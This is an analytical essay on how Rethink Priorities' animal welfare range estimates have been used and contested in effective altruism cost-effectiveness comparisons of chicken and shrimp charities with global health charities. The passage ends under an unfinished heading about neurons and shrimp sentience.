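# How Bob Fischer's welfare range estimates have been used in grantmaking and cause prioritization

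## What the estimates measure and what Fischer warned against

Bob Fischer is a professor of philosophy at Texas State University and a senior researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises charities and large donors. From May 2021 to October 2022 he led its Moral Weight Project, which tried to put benefits to animals and people on one scale. In January 2023 Rethink Priorities published a table of welfare range estimates for eleven farmed species, from pigs to silkworms. Donors, charity evaluators and writers on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, have since used the table to compare spending on chickens, shrimp and people.

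Global health charities compare their work by the number of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) they avert per dollar. One DALY is a year of healthy human life lost to death or illness. The project started because nobody had an agreed way to express a hen's release from a cage in DALYs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Fischer recalled that some funders split their money between people and animals without comparing the two, while others took a conversion rate from neuron counts or their own hunches.

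The table gives each species' *welfare range* as a fraction of the human range. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at a time. A *moral weight* is how much a being's interests count in a decision. To convert welfare ranges into moral weights, Fischer's team assumed hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

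### From traits to percentiles

Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, so Rethink Priorities looked for indirect signs. The team began with theories of what pleasure and pain do for an animal: flag what helps or threatens it, let it compare different options on a single scale, or help it learn. Each theory suggests traits that might go with stronger feelings, such as reasoning about number, anxiety-like behavior, parental care, or reversal learning (dropping a habit that no longer pays off). The team searched the scientific literature for more than 90 such traits and graded each species on each trait from "likely no" to "likely yes", or "unknown" if they found nothing relevant. They often had to write "unknown". They found very few negative results, partly because scientists seldom publish a failure to find something.

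In the project's technical report, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Laura Duffy explains how the grades became numbers. For each trait, her program drew a probability from the band that matched the grade (0.75 to 1 for "likely yes") and used it to decide at random whether the species had the trait. It counted unknown traits as absent. The program then added up the traits, giving five times the weight to those the team trusted most, and divided the total by the human total, assuming humans have every trait. It did this 10,000 times for each of eight models, which treat the sums differently (one cubes them, for example). A ninth model used only the animal's neuron count relative to a human's, and all nine got equal weight.

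Duffy then adjusted for the possibility that some animals may have more experience per second than people do. A rough proxy for this is the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady, and she gave a 28% chance that this proxy matters. She also multiplied every result by the probability that the species has any experiences at all, which makes the published figures *sentience-adjusted*. The median probability is about 0.90 for chickens. The team had not studied shrimp sentience, so she used an earlier estimate for crabs, with a median of 0.31.

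| Percentile | Pigs | Chickens | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 50th (median) | 0.515 | 0.332 | 0.031 |
| 95th | 1.031 | 0.869 | 1.149 |

The ends of these intervals come from particular models. When a reader complained that the pig interval was too wide to be useful, Duffy answered that the lower end, 0.005, came from the neuron-count model, and that the 5th percentile for pigs would be 0.20 without it. The neuron-count model also sets the lower end for chickens. It has a ninth of the weight and gives much lower values than the other models, so the 5th percentile falls among its values, and anyone who runs a calculation at that percentile is in effect using neuron-count weighting. The upper end for pigs, 1.031, comes from a model on which simpler animals feel more intensely because they cannot reason their feelings away.

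Using the median instead of the mean makes almost no difference for chickens but a large difference for shrimp. In Duffy's report, which uses a slightly different run from the published table, chickens have a median of 0.327 and a mean of 0.326. Shrimp have a median of 0.029 and a mean of 0.19, because a minority of very high results pulls the mean well above the median. Expected-value calculations normally require the mean, so a donor who multiplies the number of shrimp by the median gets a result more than six times lower than the same model's mean would give.

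Dividing the shrimp mean by the mean probability of sentience (0.434) gives a still higher estimate, very roughly 0.44, for shrimp that are assumed to be sentient. Duffy adjusted for sentience by multiplying every result by a probability. If she had instead set the range to zero in the share of cases where shrimp feel nothing, as a commenter under the estimates suggested, the shrimp mean would have stayed the same and the median would have fallen to zero.

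### The hen example

Rethink Priorities used a hypothetical example to show how to apply a welfare range. Suppose a hen's range is 10% of a human's, so if human welfare runs from −50 to 50, hers runs from −5 to 5. Suppose also that a hen in a conventional cage spends the year halfway between neutral and her worst possible state, at −2.5, and a hen in a cage-free system only a quarter of the way down, at −1.25. Moving a hen from the first system to the second gains 1.25 units. A DALY is a year of the positive half of the human range, which is 50 units, so the gain is 0.025 DALYs per hen per year, or one DALY per year for every 40 hens.

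With the published median of 0.332 in place of 10%, the gain is 0.083 DALYs per hen, or one DALY for every 12 hens. With the 5th percentile, the gain is 0.0005, so it takes about 2,000 hens to avert the equivalent of one DALY. With the 95th, it is about 0.217, so it takes fewer than five. This range doesn't include uncertainty about the other two inputs, the 50% and the 25%, which are stipulated. Estimating them would require a separate study of how badly caged and cage-free hens fare, which the welfare range doesn't measure.

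The calculation also assumes that an individual's worst state is as far below neutral as its best is above. Rethink Priorities tried to show how much this matters by supposing that humans range from 0 to 100 and hens from −9 to 1, and reported 0.225 DALYs per hen. That figure appears to be a mistake, because a quarter of 9 is 2.25, and 2.25 out of 100 is 0.0225, slightly less than in the symmetrical case. If only the hen's range is asymmetrical, the gain can at most double, to 0.05. An asymmetrical human range could increase the gain by more, because its positive part sets the size of a DALY. If humans ranged from −90 to 10, a hen with a symmetrical range would gain 0.125.

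### Fischer's cautions

Fischer called the figures "placeholders" from the start, but said they were the best available and that people could use them for decisions that cannot wait for better research. His warnings are about what the figures represent.

The estimates compare the peak intensity of different species' experiences at a given moment. When asked whether the table means that one person equals about three chickens, Fischer said no. Over a whole life, an animal with a range of 0.5 that lives 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives 80 years. Even that comparison is rarely useful to donors, who usually choose between reforms that spare some suffering and programs that save some years of life, not between creating hens and creating people. The ranges also don't measure how well any animal lives. The top of the human range is the average welfare of a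 person in full health, which is well below ecstasy.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Fischer said he wanted people to accept that vertebrates' welfare ranges are probably within a factor of ten of humans', and invertebrates' within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates'. He did not want to lobby for 0.3 as the number for chickens. Both claims assume hedonism and sentience, and his credence was 0.65 in the vertebrate claim and 0.6 in the invertebrate claim. He also did not expect donors to move their whole budgets because of a calculation. His example was someone who gives 90% to human causes and 10% to animals, and who might now shift to 60/40.

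*Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), the book that grew out of the project, keeps the modest framing, and its web page acknowledges that there is no accepted method for comparing welfare across species. According to a commenter who quotes the book in the discussion of *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* (2024), it gives 60% of the weight to a simple count of traits, 30% to a model based on neurophysiology and 10% to a model on which all species have equal ranges. In 2023 the team had left out the equality model because critics could accuse them of unfairly favoring animals. A change this large in under two years is some evidence that the team meant the word "placeholders" literally.

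In the same October 2024 discussion, Fischer observed that people on the Forum were using the figures as moral weights, and told those who reject the underlying assumptions that they "definitely shouldn't use our numbers as moral weights". He said that someone who thinks pleasure and pain are only one part of welfare should take the numbers as a baseline and adjust them.

### How far a skeptic can discount

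The 2023 post sets limits on how far to adjust the estimates. According to the post, rejecting hedonism might lower the animal figures by about two thirds, "but not by much more than that". It also says that the shortage of negative findings in the literature might justify a discount of 25–50%, but that a 90% discount on that ground would be unreasonable.

The two-thirds figure comes from a thought experiment in Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*. Tortured Tim has friends, knowledge and achievements, but he is in extreme pain. Fischer assumes that Tim's life at that moment is bad on balance, so those goods together must add less to his welfare than the pain subtracts. If pleasure and pain are symmetric, the pain subtracts half of his hedonic range, which runs from his worst pain to his greatest pleasure. The goods can therefore increase his total range to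 at most 1.5 times his hedonic range. Fischer then concedes that torture might deprive Tim of half of those goods, which raises the maximum to 2 times. He also adds non-hedonic bads, such as being violated, and gives them the same weight as the goods, which raises it to 3 times. If an animal has none of these non-hedonic goods and bads, its own range stays the same while the human range it is compared with triples, so its estimate falls to a third of its earlier value.

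The last step is weaker than it looks, because if Tim suffers some of the non-hedonic bads, they help to explain why his life is bad on balance, and the goods could be worth more than the argument allows. Fischer's setup has ten equal goods, of which Tim keeps five, and ten equal bads. If Tim suffers one of the bads, the ceiling is 3.5, and if he suffers three, it is 6. If he suffers five, the goods and bads cancel out and the case sets no ceiling. Not everyone agrees that Tim's life is bad on balance, either. Fischer told 80,000 Hours about a man at one of his talks who thought Tim's life was among the better ones. The essay also allows a factor of ten "just to be cautious", which is a 90% cut. "Not by much more" is therefore a stronger claim than the argument supports, although the broader point, that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories, seems right.

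The 25–50% isn't based on a calculation. Fischer reasons that future research will find some of the traits now marked unknown, and that gaps in the literature already lower the estimates because the simulation counted those traits as absent. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about missing data, but it doesn't address the worry that a shrimp that passes a crude test of learning gets nearly the same credit for the trait as a human. Fischer concedes that the results could change significantly if researchers found ten levels of reversal learning and shrimp reached only the second.

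Each limit also applies to a single discount, and the discounts multiply. Taking two thirds off the chicken figure for hedonism and half of the remainder for missing data reduces it from 0.332 to 0.055. Fischer regards 30% as the lowest defensible probability that chickens are sentient, and using that instead of roughly 90% reduces the figure to about 0.018. The total discount is 94%, and Fischer allows each step. In the hen example, 0.018 still comes to one DALY for about every 220 hens. Fischer names no limit for someone who rejects unitarianism, and says only that it would be reasonable to discount by "some factor or other".

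### The table without its caveats

Readers saw early that the table would circulate more widely than the text around it. Under the January 2023 post, a commenter named Sabs asked whether the takeaway was that he was worth about 50 chickens. Fischer replied that this was right only for someone who measured his value purely by the welfare he could generate, treated welfare as intensity of pleasure and pain, accepted symmetry and ignored all indirect effects. Another commenter, Nathan, said that this caveat belonged in big letters on the graph and in the Twitter thread promoting it, because people were bound to misread the numbers. Someone replied to confirm that the thread now had a clarification. The chart's title included the word "placeholder", but it also included "life years", which encourages the reading Fischer was trying to prevent.

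A month later Nuño Sempere (2023), in *A Bayesian Adjustment to Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates*, used the chicken estimate as evidence to update his own prior. He had assigned a 40% probability to not caring about chicken suffering at all, and 60% to caring between 1/5,000 and 1/100 as much as he cares about a human, moment for moment. He put the chance that the research had gone wrong at 50%. The update raised his average value for a chicken from 0.00172 to 0.00196, about 1/170 of the published median, and he concluded that people with strong priors can ignore the estimates.

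Sempere admitted to three shortcuts. He used discrete probabilities instead of densities, used a point estimate instead of the interval, and, most seriously, treated welfare ranges as the relative value of humans and animals, which he knew was wrong. His assumptions also nearly settled the outcome in advance. His model assumed that sound research would land within a factor of ten of the truth, so a finding of 0.332 could only support values above 0.033, and his prior gave those almost no probability. Fischer replied that such priors are probably not about welfare ranges, are uncalibrated and biased, and that people should basically ignore them. Sempere had already agreed with the first point. He had calculated how well the estimate matched his own values, and put the chance that it didn't match them at 99.5%. That is a coherent question to ask, but the answer doesn't correct an estimate of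 how much a hen can feel.

Brobin (2026) repeated the complaint on June 9 in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, writing that many effective altruists had too much confidence in the figures. He criticized the trait count in particular because it penalizes species that nobody has studied, ignores differences of degree, and would probably give different answers with 5,000 traits instead of 48. He added that the choice and weighting of models rest on the researchers' own judgment in a very young field.

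Fischer replied the next day that he agreed with all of these limitations. He said that correcting them would change the estimates in different directions, since better data would raise the figures for fish and flies, while scoring traits by degree would lower others. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own, and said that not stressing the thinking behind them was one of the project's "comms failures". By his account, the results depend heavily on two prior commitments, which are that hedonism makes large differences between species unlikely and that researchers should not posit a difference they cannot justify. Someone who thinks researchers should instead have to justify assuming similarity has much less reason to start from 0.332. Fischer ended by saying that low confidence in the estimates is appropriate, and that the alternatives don't deserve more confidence.

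## Chickens, global health and the 2024 debate week

The best-known use of the chicken estimate appears in Ariel Simnegar's *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* (2023). Open Philanthropy, a large funder now named Coefficient Giving, divides its giving between work on the long-run future and "neartermist" work on present problems. By Simnegar's count, animals received an average of 17% of the neartermist money each year, and he argued that their share should grow over several years toward a majority. His main premise was that cage-free campaigns, which press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, do on the order of 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the top charities of GiveWell, an evaluator of global health charities.

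Simnegar thought this margin was large enough to withstand most objections. The campaigns would still be ahead by ten to one if pleasure and pain were only 1% of what matters, or if a unit of human welfare were worth 100 times as much as a unit of a chicken's. Accepting both views divides the margin by 10,000, which puts GiveWell's charities ahead by ten to one.

### Reconstructing the thousandfold claim

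Hamish McDoodles objected in the comments that the post didn't show its calculation, and tried to reconstruct it. He started with 41 chicken-years affected per dollar, the median from Saulius Simcikas's 2019 study of corporate campaigns. He multiplied this by the published welfare range of 0.332, and then by 50%, his guess at how much of a hen's welfare a cage takes away. The result is 6.8 DALYs per dollar. GiveWell's charities save a child's life for about $5,000, which at 50 years per life is 0.01 DALYs per dollar. By this estimate, the campaigns are about 700 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities.

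The welfare range is the most uncertain of the estimated inputs. Its interval, 0.002 to 0.869, spans a factor of more than 400, while the interval for chicken-years, 9.6 to 120, spans a factor of 12.5. The 50% has no interval because McDoodles, as he said, made it up. If the 50% is held fixed, multiplying all the low ends gives a ratio of about 1, and multiplying all the high ends gives about 5,200. McDoodles reported a range of 0.1 to 10,000, but he seems to have varied the 50% too.

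Simnegar replied that this method exaggerates the uncertainty, since the inputs are unlikely to all turn out low. He guessed that at a true 5th percentile the campaigns would still be several times better than GiveWell's charities. That looks about right on McDoodles's inputs, since combining the neuron-count figure of 0.002 with middling values for the other inputs gives a ratio of about 4. Most of the spread thus comes from disagreement about whether to weight animals by their neurons.

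Simnegar also said he had left the calculation out because he didn't want a precise multiple to understate the uncertainty, and because he believed most plausible inputs would give something near 1,000 once one accepted the welfare ranges. He cited an estimate of 1,710 by Vasco Grilo, a frequent writer on the Forum. McDoodles said this made the case much stronger, but his objection was still fair. Assuming a gain of a quarter instead of a half, as in the hen example, would reduce 700 to 340, and readers of the post couldn't see that it relied on any such assumption.

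Fischer told McDoodles that he regretted leading with point estimates. He agreed that Open Philanthropy should probably spend more on animals, but said he had no idea whether there were good ways to spend another $100 million on them right away. Open Philanthropy answered that its own estimate of the gap was within one order of magnitude, not three.

### The vote

The same sum came up a year later in the EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week*, held from October 7 to 13, 2024. Voters used a sliding scale from 0 (fully disagree) to 1 (fully agree) to rate the claim that an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health. The EA Forum counted 564 votes, with a mean of 0.70. Nineteen people chose exactly 0.

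The voters were people who visited the Forum that week and wanted to vote, so the mean describes them and not effective altruists in general. Animal advocates also had more reason to take part. In *weeatquince's Quick takes*, weeatquince (2024) wrote that people in animal welfare feel short of money and hoped the debate would shift some their way. In the same discussion, Michael St. Jules, a former Rethink Priorities researcher, said that effective animal advocacy overlaps more with effective altruism than global health does, so its supporters are more likely to be on the Forum. A user named CB agreed that there was a bias but had still expected global health, the more established cause, to do better. Correcting the mean for this bias would require knowing who did not take part.

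The wording also helped the animal side. A footnote allowed the money to be spent over any period. Abraham Rowe, who had spent years working on corporate campaigns, voted "strongly agree" because of that footnote, and said he would strongly disagree if the money had to be spent within two years. The motion was also about "extra" money, so people could vote for it even if they wanted global health to have a larger share of the total than animal welfare. David Moss reported that the effective altruists his team surveyed wanted that split, but also wanted animals to get more than they were getting.

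### How far voters relied on the ranges

In *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed*, AGB (2024) noted that many posts that week referred to the welfare ranges. AGB found a multiplier of more than 100 in favor of chickens very credible if the ranges are right. One voter, Aaron Bergman, wrote a highly upvoted comment in Tremlett's *Discussion thread* (2024) quoting Duffy's finding that cage-free campaigns avert over ten times as much suffering as the Against Malaria Foundation, one of GiveWell's top charities. That finding uses welfare ranges based roughly on Rethink Priorities' results. Jeff Kaufman, who voted 0, answered that the finding was less robust than it seemed. He wrote that anyone who values one person above all the bees in a hive gives bees a weight a thousand times lower than Rethink Priorities does.

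Other voters reached a view without the ranges. A commenter named lilly, who works in global health, moderately favored animals because so little money goes to them and the cruelty is so vast. Emre Kaplan, who works in animal welfare, doubted that the ranges could settle how much leaving a cage matters to a hen. He thought researchers should compare specific experiences instead of whole capacities. In *Which arguments do you find compelling in debate week?*, Nathan Young (2024) recorded Henry Howard's complaint that the intervals are too wide to help produce a cost-benefit analysis.

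Jackson Wagner, who voted 0.32, complained that people treated the figures "as if they are unvarnished truth". When another user asked for an example, he named a website about the effects of foods, which took its animal weights from the project and cited it only in a small footnote on a secondary page. But he also wrote that he would probably favor animals if only the direct effects counted. He voted the other way largely because he expected global health work to do more for the long-run future and for the reputation of effective altruism, so his low vote, like Rowe's high one, was not a judgment on the ranges.

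About three quarters of voters left no comment, so the number who relied on the welfare ranges is unknown. Commenters who said how much better animal spending was relied mainly on the ranges. Some commenters judged it better based on neglect and the scale of the suffering alone.

Simnegar made a similar point about his earlier critics in *The Marginal $100m Would Be Far Better Spent on Animal Welfare Than Global Health* (2024), posted during the week. The researcher Carl Shulman rejected the Moral Weight Project but still favored animal work over Open Philanthropy's other near-term grants because animal work was so neglected. McDoodles preferred neuron counts, and first used them to calculate that the campaigns were 0.7 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. After a reader corrected his arithmetic, the figure rose to 7 times, and he accepted that the campaigns were more cost-effective.

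### Why the estimates ran from 35 to 1,500

A Rethink Priorities website gave a cost-effectiveness multiple of 35 for cage-free campaigns, a report by Duffy gave about 60, and Grilo gave 1,500. All three used the same welfare range and nearly the same sources. titotal (2024) rebuilt the Rethink Priorities calculation to find out why they differed, in *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, posted on October 14, the day after the debate week ended.

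The calculation starts with hens per dollar. From 2005 to 2018, advocacy groups spent about $57 million on cage-free campaigns and won commitments covering a flock of 310 million hens. Simcikas estimated a 64% chance that companies would follow through and assumed that a commitment lasts 15 years. By titotal's account, this comes to 42 hens per dollar, each living about 1.3 years in the better system. This figure reflects past campaigns, and many of the companies that were easiest to persuade have already made commitments. Rethink Priorities therefore reduced it by 20–60%, a range titotal describes as a guess. A 40% reduction leaves 25 hens per dollar.

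The next step uses the Welfare Footprint Project's estimates of how many hours animals spend in pain of different intensities. The project estimates that a caged hen spends 323 hours of her laying life deprived of a nest, compared with 16 for a cage-free hen, and classes this deprivation as disabling pain. Rethink Priorities counts a year of disabling pain as 2 to 10 DALYs, so avoiding 307 hours of it averts 0.07 to 0.35 DALYs. After adding the other pains, titotal arrived at 0.24 DALYs per hen, 80% of it from disabling pain, before any adjustment for species.

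Multiplying 25 hens by 0.24 and by the welfare range of 0.332 gives about 2 DALYs averted per dollar. The Against Malaria Foundation averts about 0.02 DALYs per dollar, so the hen campaigns are roughly 100 times as cost-effective by this estimate. By the same method, campaigns to improve the lives of broilers, the chickens raised for meat, are about 12 times as cost-effective as the foundation.

The 0.24 is very close to the 0.25 that Rethink Priorities stipulated in its hen example, but this may be a coincidence. That example uses a symmetrical scale, on which the worst possible year is as bad as losing one healthy year. In this calculation, a year of disabling pain is 2 to 10 times as bad as losing a healthy year, and a year of excruciating pain is 60 to 150 times as bad. The welfare range and the pain weights are therefore on different scales, and a calculation that multiplies them mixes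 the two. Kaplan called the conversion from pain to DALYs the core question and wanted biologists, animal behavior experts and health experts to study it properly.

titotal traced the lower figure of 60 to an apparent mistake. Duffy's model gave caged hens a laying life of 1.6 years and cage-free hens 1.2, but kept the same total hours of pain. This spread the caged hens' suffering over more time and cut the benefit by around 40%. A reply from Rethink Priorities defended the longer lifespan, since farms more often extend the laying life of caged hens, but agreed that the model hadn't adjusted the hours. The writer couldn't say whether this was deliberate caution or an oversight, and called titotal's alternative sensible. As for the 35, titotal couldn't explain it and suspected that the website's default values were wrong.

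Grilo's 1,500 comes mainly from pain weights about ten times higher. titotal also thought Grilo had not discounted future campaigns, but Grilo replied that his latest estimate did, and it still came to 1,510. He defended the weights by asking how much excruciating pain would cancel out a day of healthy life. The answer is about 15 minutes with Rethink Priorities' weights and 0.864 seconds with his, a roughly thousandfold difference. His evidence is a guess that many people would end their lives after a few seconds of such pain, which is very weak support for a number that can change the result tenfold. Still, other commenters agreed with him that Rethink Priorities' weights were too low. One gave the good reason that most of the people whose answers set disability weights aren't hedonists and value their lives for more than pleasure.

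Another adjustment would lower the results. Open Philanthropy had said that the next dollar for animal campaigns does about a fifth as much good as the average in Simcikas's study. A commenter pointed out that titotal had kept 60% of that average, and that keeping 20% would divide the results by three, reducing the multiple for cage-free campaigns to about 33.

Using neuron counts in place of the welfare range, titotal found cage-free campaigns about as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, at 17 DALYs per $1,000 compared with 20. McDoodles had used nearly the same neuron ratio but found the campaigns 7 times as cost-effective as global health. Three other inputs explain the whole difference: McDoodles used 41 chicken-years to titotal's 25 hens, a loss of one half to titotal's roughly one quarter, and $100 per DALY for global health to titotal's $50. With neuron counts, animal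 campaigns therefore come out ahead only on the more generous inputs, and the concession that Simnegar quoted from McDoodles is weaker than it looked.

### Whether larger minds have more at stake

Philip Trammell's *Experience size*, posted on the first day of the debate week, raised a problem that better data on hens would not fix. A larger population can have more welfare than a smaller one even if nobody in it is happier. A commenter in Tremlett's thread quoted Trammell as saying that the size of an individual's experience is "closely analogous" to this. If so, the welfare in an experience depends on its size as well as its intensity, but the welfare ranges compare only intensity. If a person's experience is larger than a hen's, equally intense pain amounts to more suffering in the person, and the chicken figure has to be reduced in proportion. A tenfold difference in size would reduce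 it from 0.332 to 0.033, and titotal's multiple from 100 to 10.

Rethink Priorities had earlier examined the related idea that one brain might contain many conscious subsystems, each with its own pain. St. Jules, who co-wrote that work, said under Simnegar's 2023 post that a person probably can't experience suffering hundreds of times simultaneously. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks a large brain holds many sufferers, but not to Trammell if he means that there is one sufferer with more experience. Trammell's argument is still a reason to think the table may leave something out, though it is hard to quantify because nobody knows how to measure the size of an experience.

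Shulman had made a different argument for large minds in 2023, based on the possibility that welfare scales with the amount of computation in a brain. If an elephant's value is fixed at 1, that possibility makes a fruit fly worth almost nothing, which hardly changes the fly's average value across theories. If the fly's value is fixed at 1 instead, the same possibility makes the elephant worth millions and dominates the elephant's average. Rethink Priorities fixed the human value, and Shulman thought this choice had largely determined the result in advance.

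A rough calculation for chickens gives neuron counts a ninth of the weight, as the project did, and uses 0.332 for the other eight ninths. A chicken is then worth about 0.30 of a human if the human's value is fixed at 1. If the chicken's value is fixed at 1 instead, a human is worth about 41 chickens, so a chicken is worth 0.024 of a human. Using that figure would reduce titotal's multiple from 100 to about 7.

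Fischer replied that his team had considered the problem at length and still thought the approach worth developing. More neurons might mean more intense pain, he wrote, but they might also mean more intelligence and so less need for intense pain. He wanted a method whose results an improbable theory could not dominate just because it implied the largest difference between humans and other animals. This is a good reason to distrust the calculation that holds the chicken's value constant, but it doesn't show that holding the human's value constant is right. St. Jules argued for holding the human value constant because people know the value of experience from their own case and theorize about other animals from there. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, and Fischer promised to think more about how much the problem would change the results.

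### Laing's critique and neuron counts

Nick Laing's *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, posted on October 11, identified four critical junctures where he thought the project's choices favored animals. The discussion included Fischer's warning about using the figures as moral weights and an argument about neuron counts that continued under titotal's post. One commenter concluded from the exchange that neuron counts had too little support among scientists to be presented as a comparable option to the welfare ranges. Another replied that pain researchers mostly ask whether an animal feels pain, not how much, so their silence on neuron counts is weak evidence either way. The reply seems right, but it also means that this research doesn't positively support weighting by neuron count.

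McDoodles had defended neuron counts as simple and consistent with common intuitions, since they make about 300 chicken-years equal to one human year. St. Jules, who had once defended them himself, answered that other simple methods are more plausible. One could assume that all animals capable of suffering have similar ranges, treat disabling pain as equally bad in any animal that has it, or count how many steps of pain an animal can tell apart. He said each method would put chickens above a tenth of the human range if chickens are sentient. He responded to the suggestion that human self-awareness makes pain far worse by arguing that intense pain takes over attention and leaves little room for self-awareness.

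St. Jules makes the stronger case in this exchange on chickens, but the critique is still right that the choice of method matters a great deal. Switching from the welfare range to neuron counts divides titotal's result by more than 100, a larger effect than that of any error or disagreement he found in the rest of the calculation.

### Fischer's hundredfold reply

A reader named Joel once raised theories on which welfare includes more than pleasure and pain. Fischer replied that even if these other goods and bads made the human welfare range 100 times larger relative to every other animal's, corporate campaigns would still look really good in many cost-effectiveness calculations. The estimates above can be used to check this claim.

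| Estimate for chicken campaigns | Multiple of top global health charities | After dividing by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Grilo | 1,500 | 15 |
| McDoodles's reconstruction | 700 | 7 |
| titotal, cage-free | 100 | 1 |
| Duffy | 60 | 0.6 |
| titotal, with the lower value for new spending | 33 | 0.3 |
| titotal, broilers | 12 | 0.1 |

Fischer's reply holds for the first two rows. On titotal's figures, cage-free campaigns would only match the Against Malaria Foundation. That is still a high standard for a charity, but it is no reason to move money from people to hens. With the lower value for new spending, the campaigns would fall behind. But Fischer expected that rejecting hedonism would probably lower the estimates less than tenfold, far less than a hundredfold discount. Even with a tenfold discount, every row stays above 1, though broilers only just. The case for chickens can therefore survive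 a discount of the size he expected, but the thousandfold margin that made it seem safe against almost any objection depended on generous inputs.

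## Shrimp estimates and the charity evaluators

Whether a donor should prefer helping shrimp to helping hens can depend on using the mean or the median welfare range for shrimp, though not on the same choice for chickens. This became a practical question because the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity founded in 2021, lets donors help more than a thousand shrimp per dollar.

### What a stunner buys

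The charity gives shrimp producers electrical stunners, which should knock the animals out within a second. Without stunners, shrimp usually suffocate in air or die in ice slurry. Slurry takes more than about 30 seconds to kill them, but Aaron Boddy, the charity's chief operations officer, says workers typically dip the crates for only a few seconds, so the shrimp then suffocate or are crushed.

A stunner costs about $55,000, and the producer must agree to stun at least 120 million shrimp a year, or about 2,200 shrimp per dollar per year. Animal Charity Evaluators, a nonprofit that recommends animal charities, counted eight stunners delivered and agreements for 17 in total, covering a projected 3.3 billion shrimp a year, in *Shrimp Welfare Project* (2025). It also saw a small risk that misused stunners would increase suffering.

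Each shrimp gets relief only during its last minutes or hours. The benefit of a donation is therefore a very large number of shrimp multiplied by a very short time and by the welfare range, which is by far the least certain of the three. As Duffy notes, even the wide interval published for the range assumes the project's method is sound, so it leaves out doubts about the method.

### Three ways to multiply

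A 2023 analysis on the EA Forum compared stunners with corporate campaigns for hens. It multiplied five uncertain quantities: shrimp per dollar (about 14,800), the time a shrimp takes to die, the severity of the pain, the chance that stunning works (two in three), and the welfare range. It modeled the time to death as a lognormal distribution with a stated mean of 20 minutes and a stated 97.5th percentile of three hours. No lognormal distribution has both, so the 20 minutes is probably the median. The results are in hours of disabling pain averted per dollar, weighted by welfare range.

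| Program | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shrimp stunning, no cap on the range | 62 | 1,660 |
| Shrimp stunning, range capped at the human level | 63 | 1,156 |
| Shrimp stunning, range capped at a tenth of the human level | 51 | 373 |
| Hen campaigns, range capped at the human level | 2,935 | 4,811 |

When both welfare ranges are capped at the human level, the median for hens is 46 times the median for shrimp, but the mean is only about four times as high. The caps barely change the shrimp median, but the stricter cap cuts the shrimp mean by more than three quarters. Most of the extreme values come from the model that assumes simpler animals feel more intensely.

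This is a fair use of a welfare range. Multiplying each animal's hours of pain by its range puts shrimp and hen pain on a common scale, provided that disabling pain takes up the same share of both ranges. The comparison also doesn't depend on how either animal compares with people, so the ranking would stay the same if both ranges were ten times too high.

In November 2024, an essay on the Forum used a much shorter calculation to argue for donating to the charity. Its author multiplied 1,500 shrimp per dollar per year by 3.1% and concluded that a dollar does as much good as sparing 46.5 people the pain of slowly freezing and suffocating. The figure rises to 285 people with the mean of 19%, which the author rightly preferred.

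The essay presents 3.1% as how intensely shrimp suffer compared with humans. The published figure is sentience-adjusted, meaning it is discounted for the chance that shrimp are not sentient, so it is lower than the estimate for a shrimp that does feel pain. The distinction doesn't affect an expected-value calculation, but it matters when the author argues that an experience 3% as bad as a human's is still serious. That argument is about shrimp that do feel pain, so the higher estimate applies and would make the argument stronger.

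A bigger problem is that the figure of 46.5 deaths can be misread as lives saved, when it refers to deaths made painless. At 20 minutes each, those deaths involve 15.5 hours of human suffering. On the pain weights Rethink Priorities used for hens, that is 0.004 to 0.018 DALYs if the pain is disabling and 0.11 to 0.27 if it is excruciating, the worst grade on the Welfare Footprint scale. The Against Malaria Foundation averts about 0.02 DALYs per dollar. One year of stunning could therefore be less cost-effective than malaria nets or up to 13 times as cost-effective, depending on how painful suffocation is.

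The third calculation, Grilo's *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative* (2024), does convert to DALYs. It multiplies 15,000 shrimp per dollar by 0.0426 DALYs per shrimp to get 639 DALYs per dollar, about 64,000 times Grilo's figure for GiveWell's top charities. The 15,000 nearly matches the first analysis mostly by coincidence, since the earlier author assumed about 5,000 shrimp a year for three years and Grilo apparently assumed 1,500 a year for ten.

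The 0.0426 is the median welfare range of 0.031 multiplied by the 1.37 years of very happy life that Grilo thinks a shrimp gains, on its own scale, from being stunned. He assumed that 95% of the shrimp would otherwise suffocate, with 30 minutes of disabling pain and about 7.6 minutes of excruciating pain. He calculated the 7.6 minutes using the ratio of excruciating to disabling pain in an estimate for ice slurry. As in his hen estimate, he weighted excruciating pain at 100,000 times the intensity of a very happy life, so those 7.6 minutes account for more than 99.9% of the result. When he cut his weight for disabling pain to a tenth, an earlier version of the shrimp estimate fell from 433 to 431.

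Grilo's use of the range is harder to defend than the hen comparison. The project's scale is symmetrical, so it can't include a pain 100,000 times as bad as a very happy life is good. Multiplying by 0.031 could still be right if agony outweighs happiness by the same factor in shrimp as in people, but the project has no evidence on whether it does.

Replacing his pain weights with Rethink Priorities' middle values (6 DALYs for a year of disabling pain and 105 for excruciating) lowers the shrimp estimate from 639 to about 0.8. Titotal's estimate for cage-free hen campaigns, which used similar weights, was 2, more than twice as high. If both calculations use the mean welfare range instead of the median, the hen estimate stays at about 2 and the shrimp estimate rises to 5, which reverses the ranking by about the same margin.

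Expected-value calculations require the mean, but the mean for shrimp is high largely because of a model that many readers find implausible. Someone who rejects that model should drop it or cap its results, then take the mean. Using the median also removes the influence of the high values, but it doesn't require anyone to justify discounting them.

### Neurons and the risk that shrimp feel nothing

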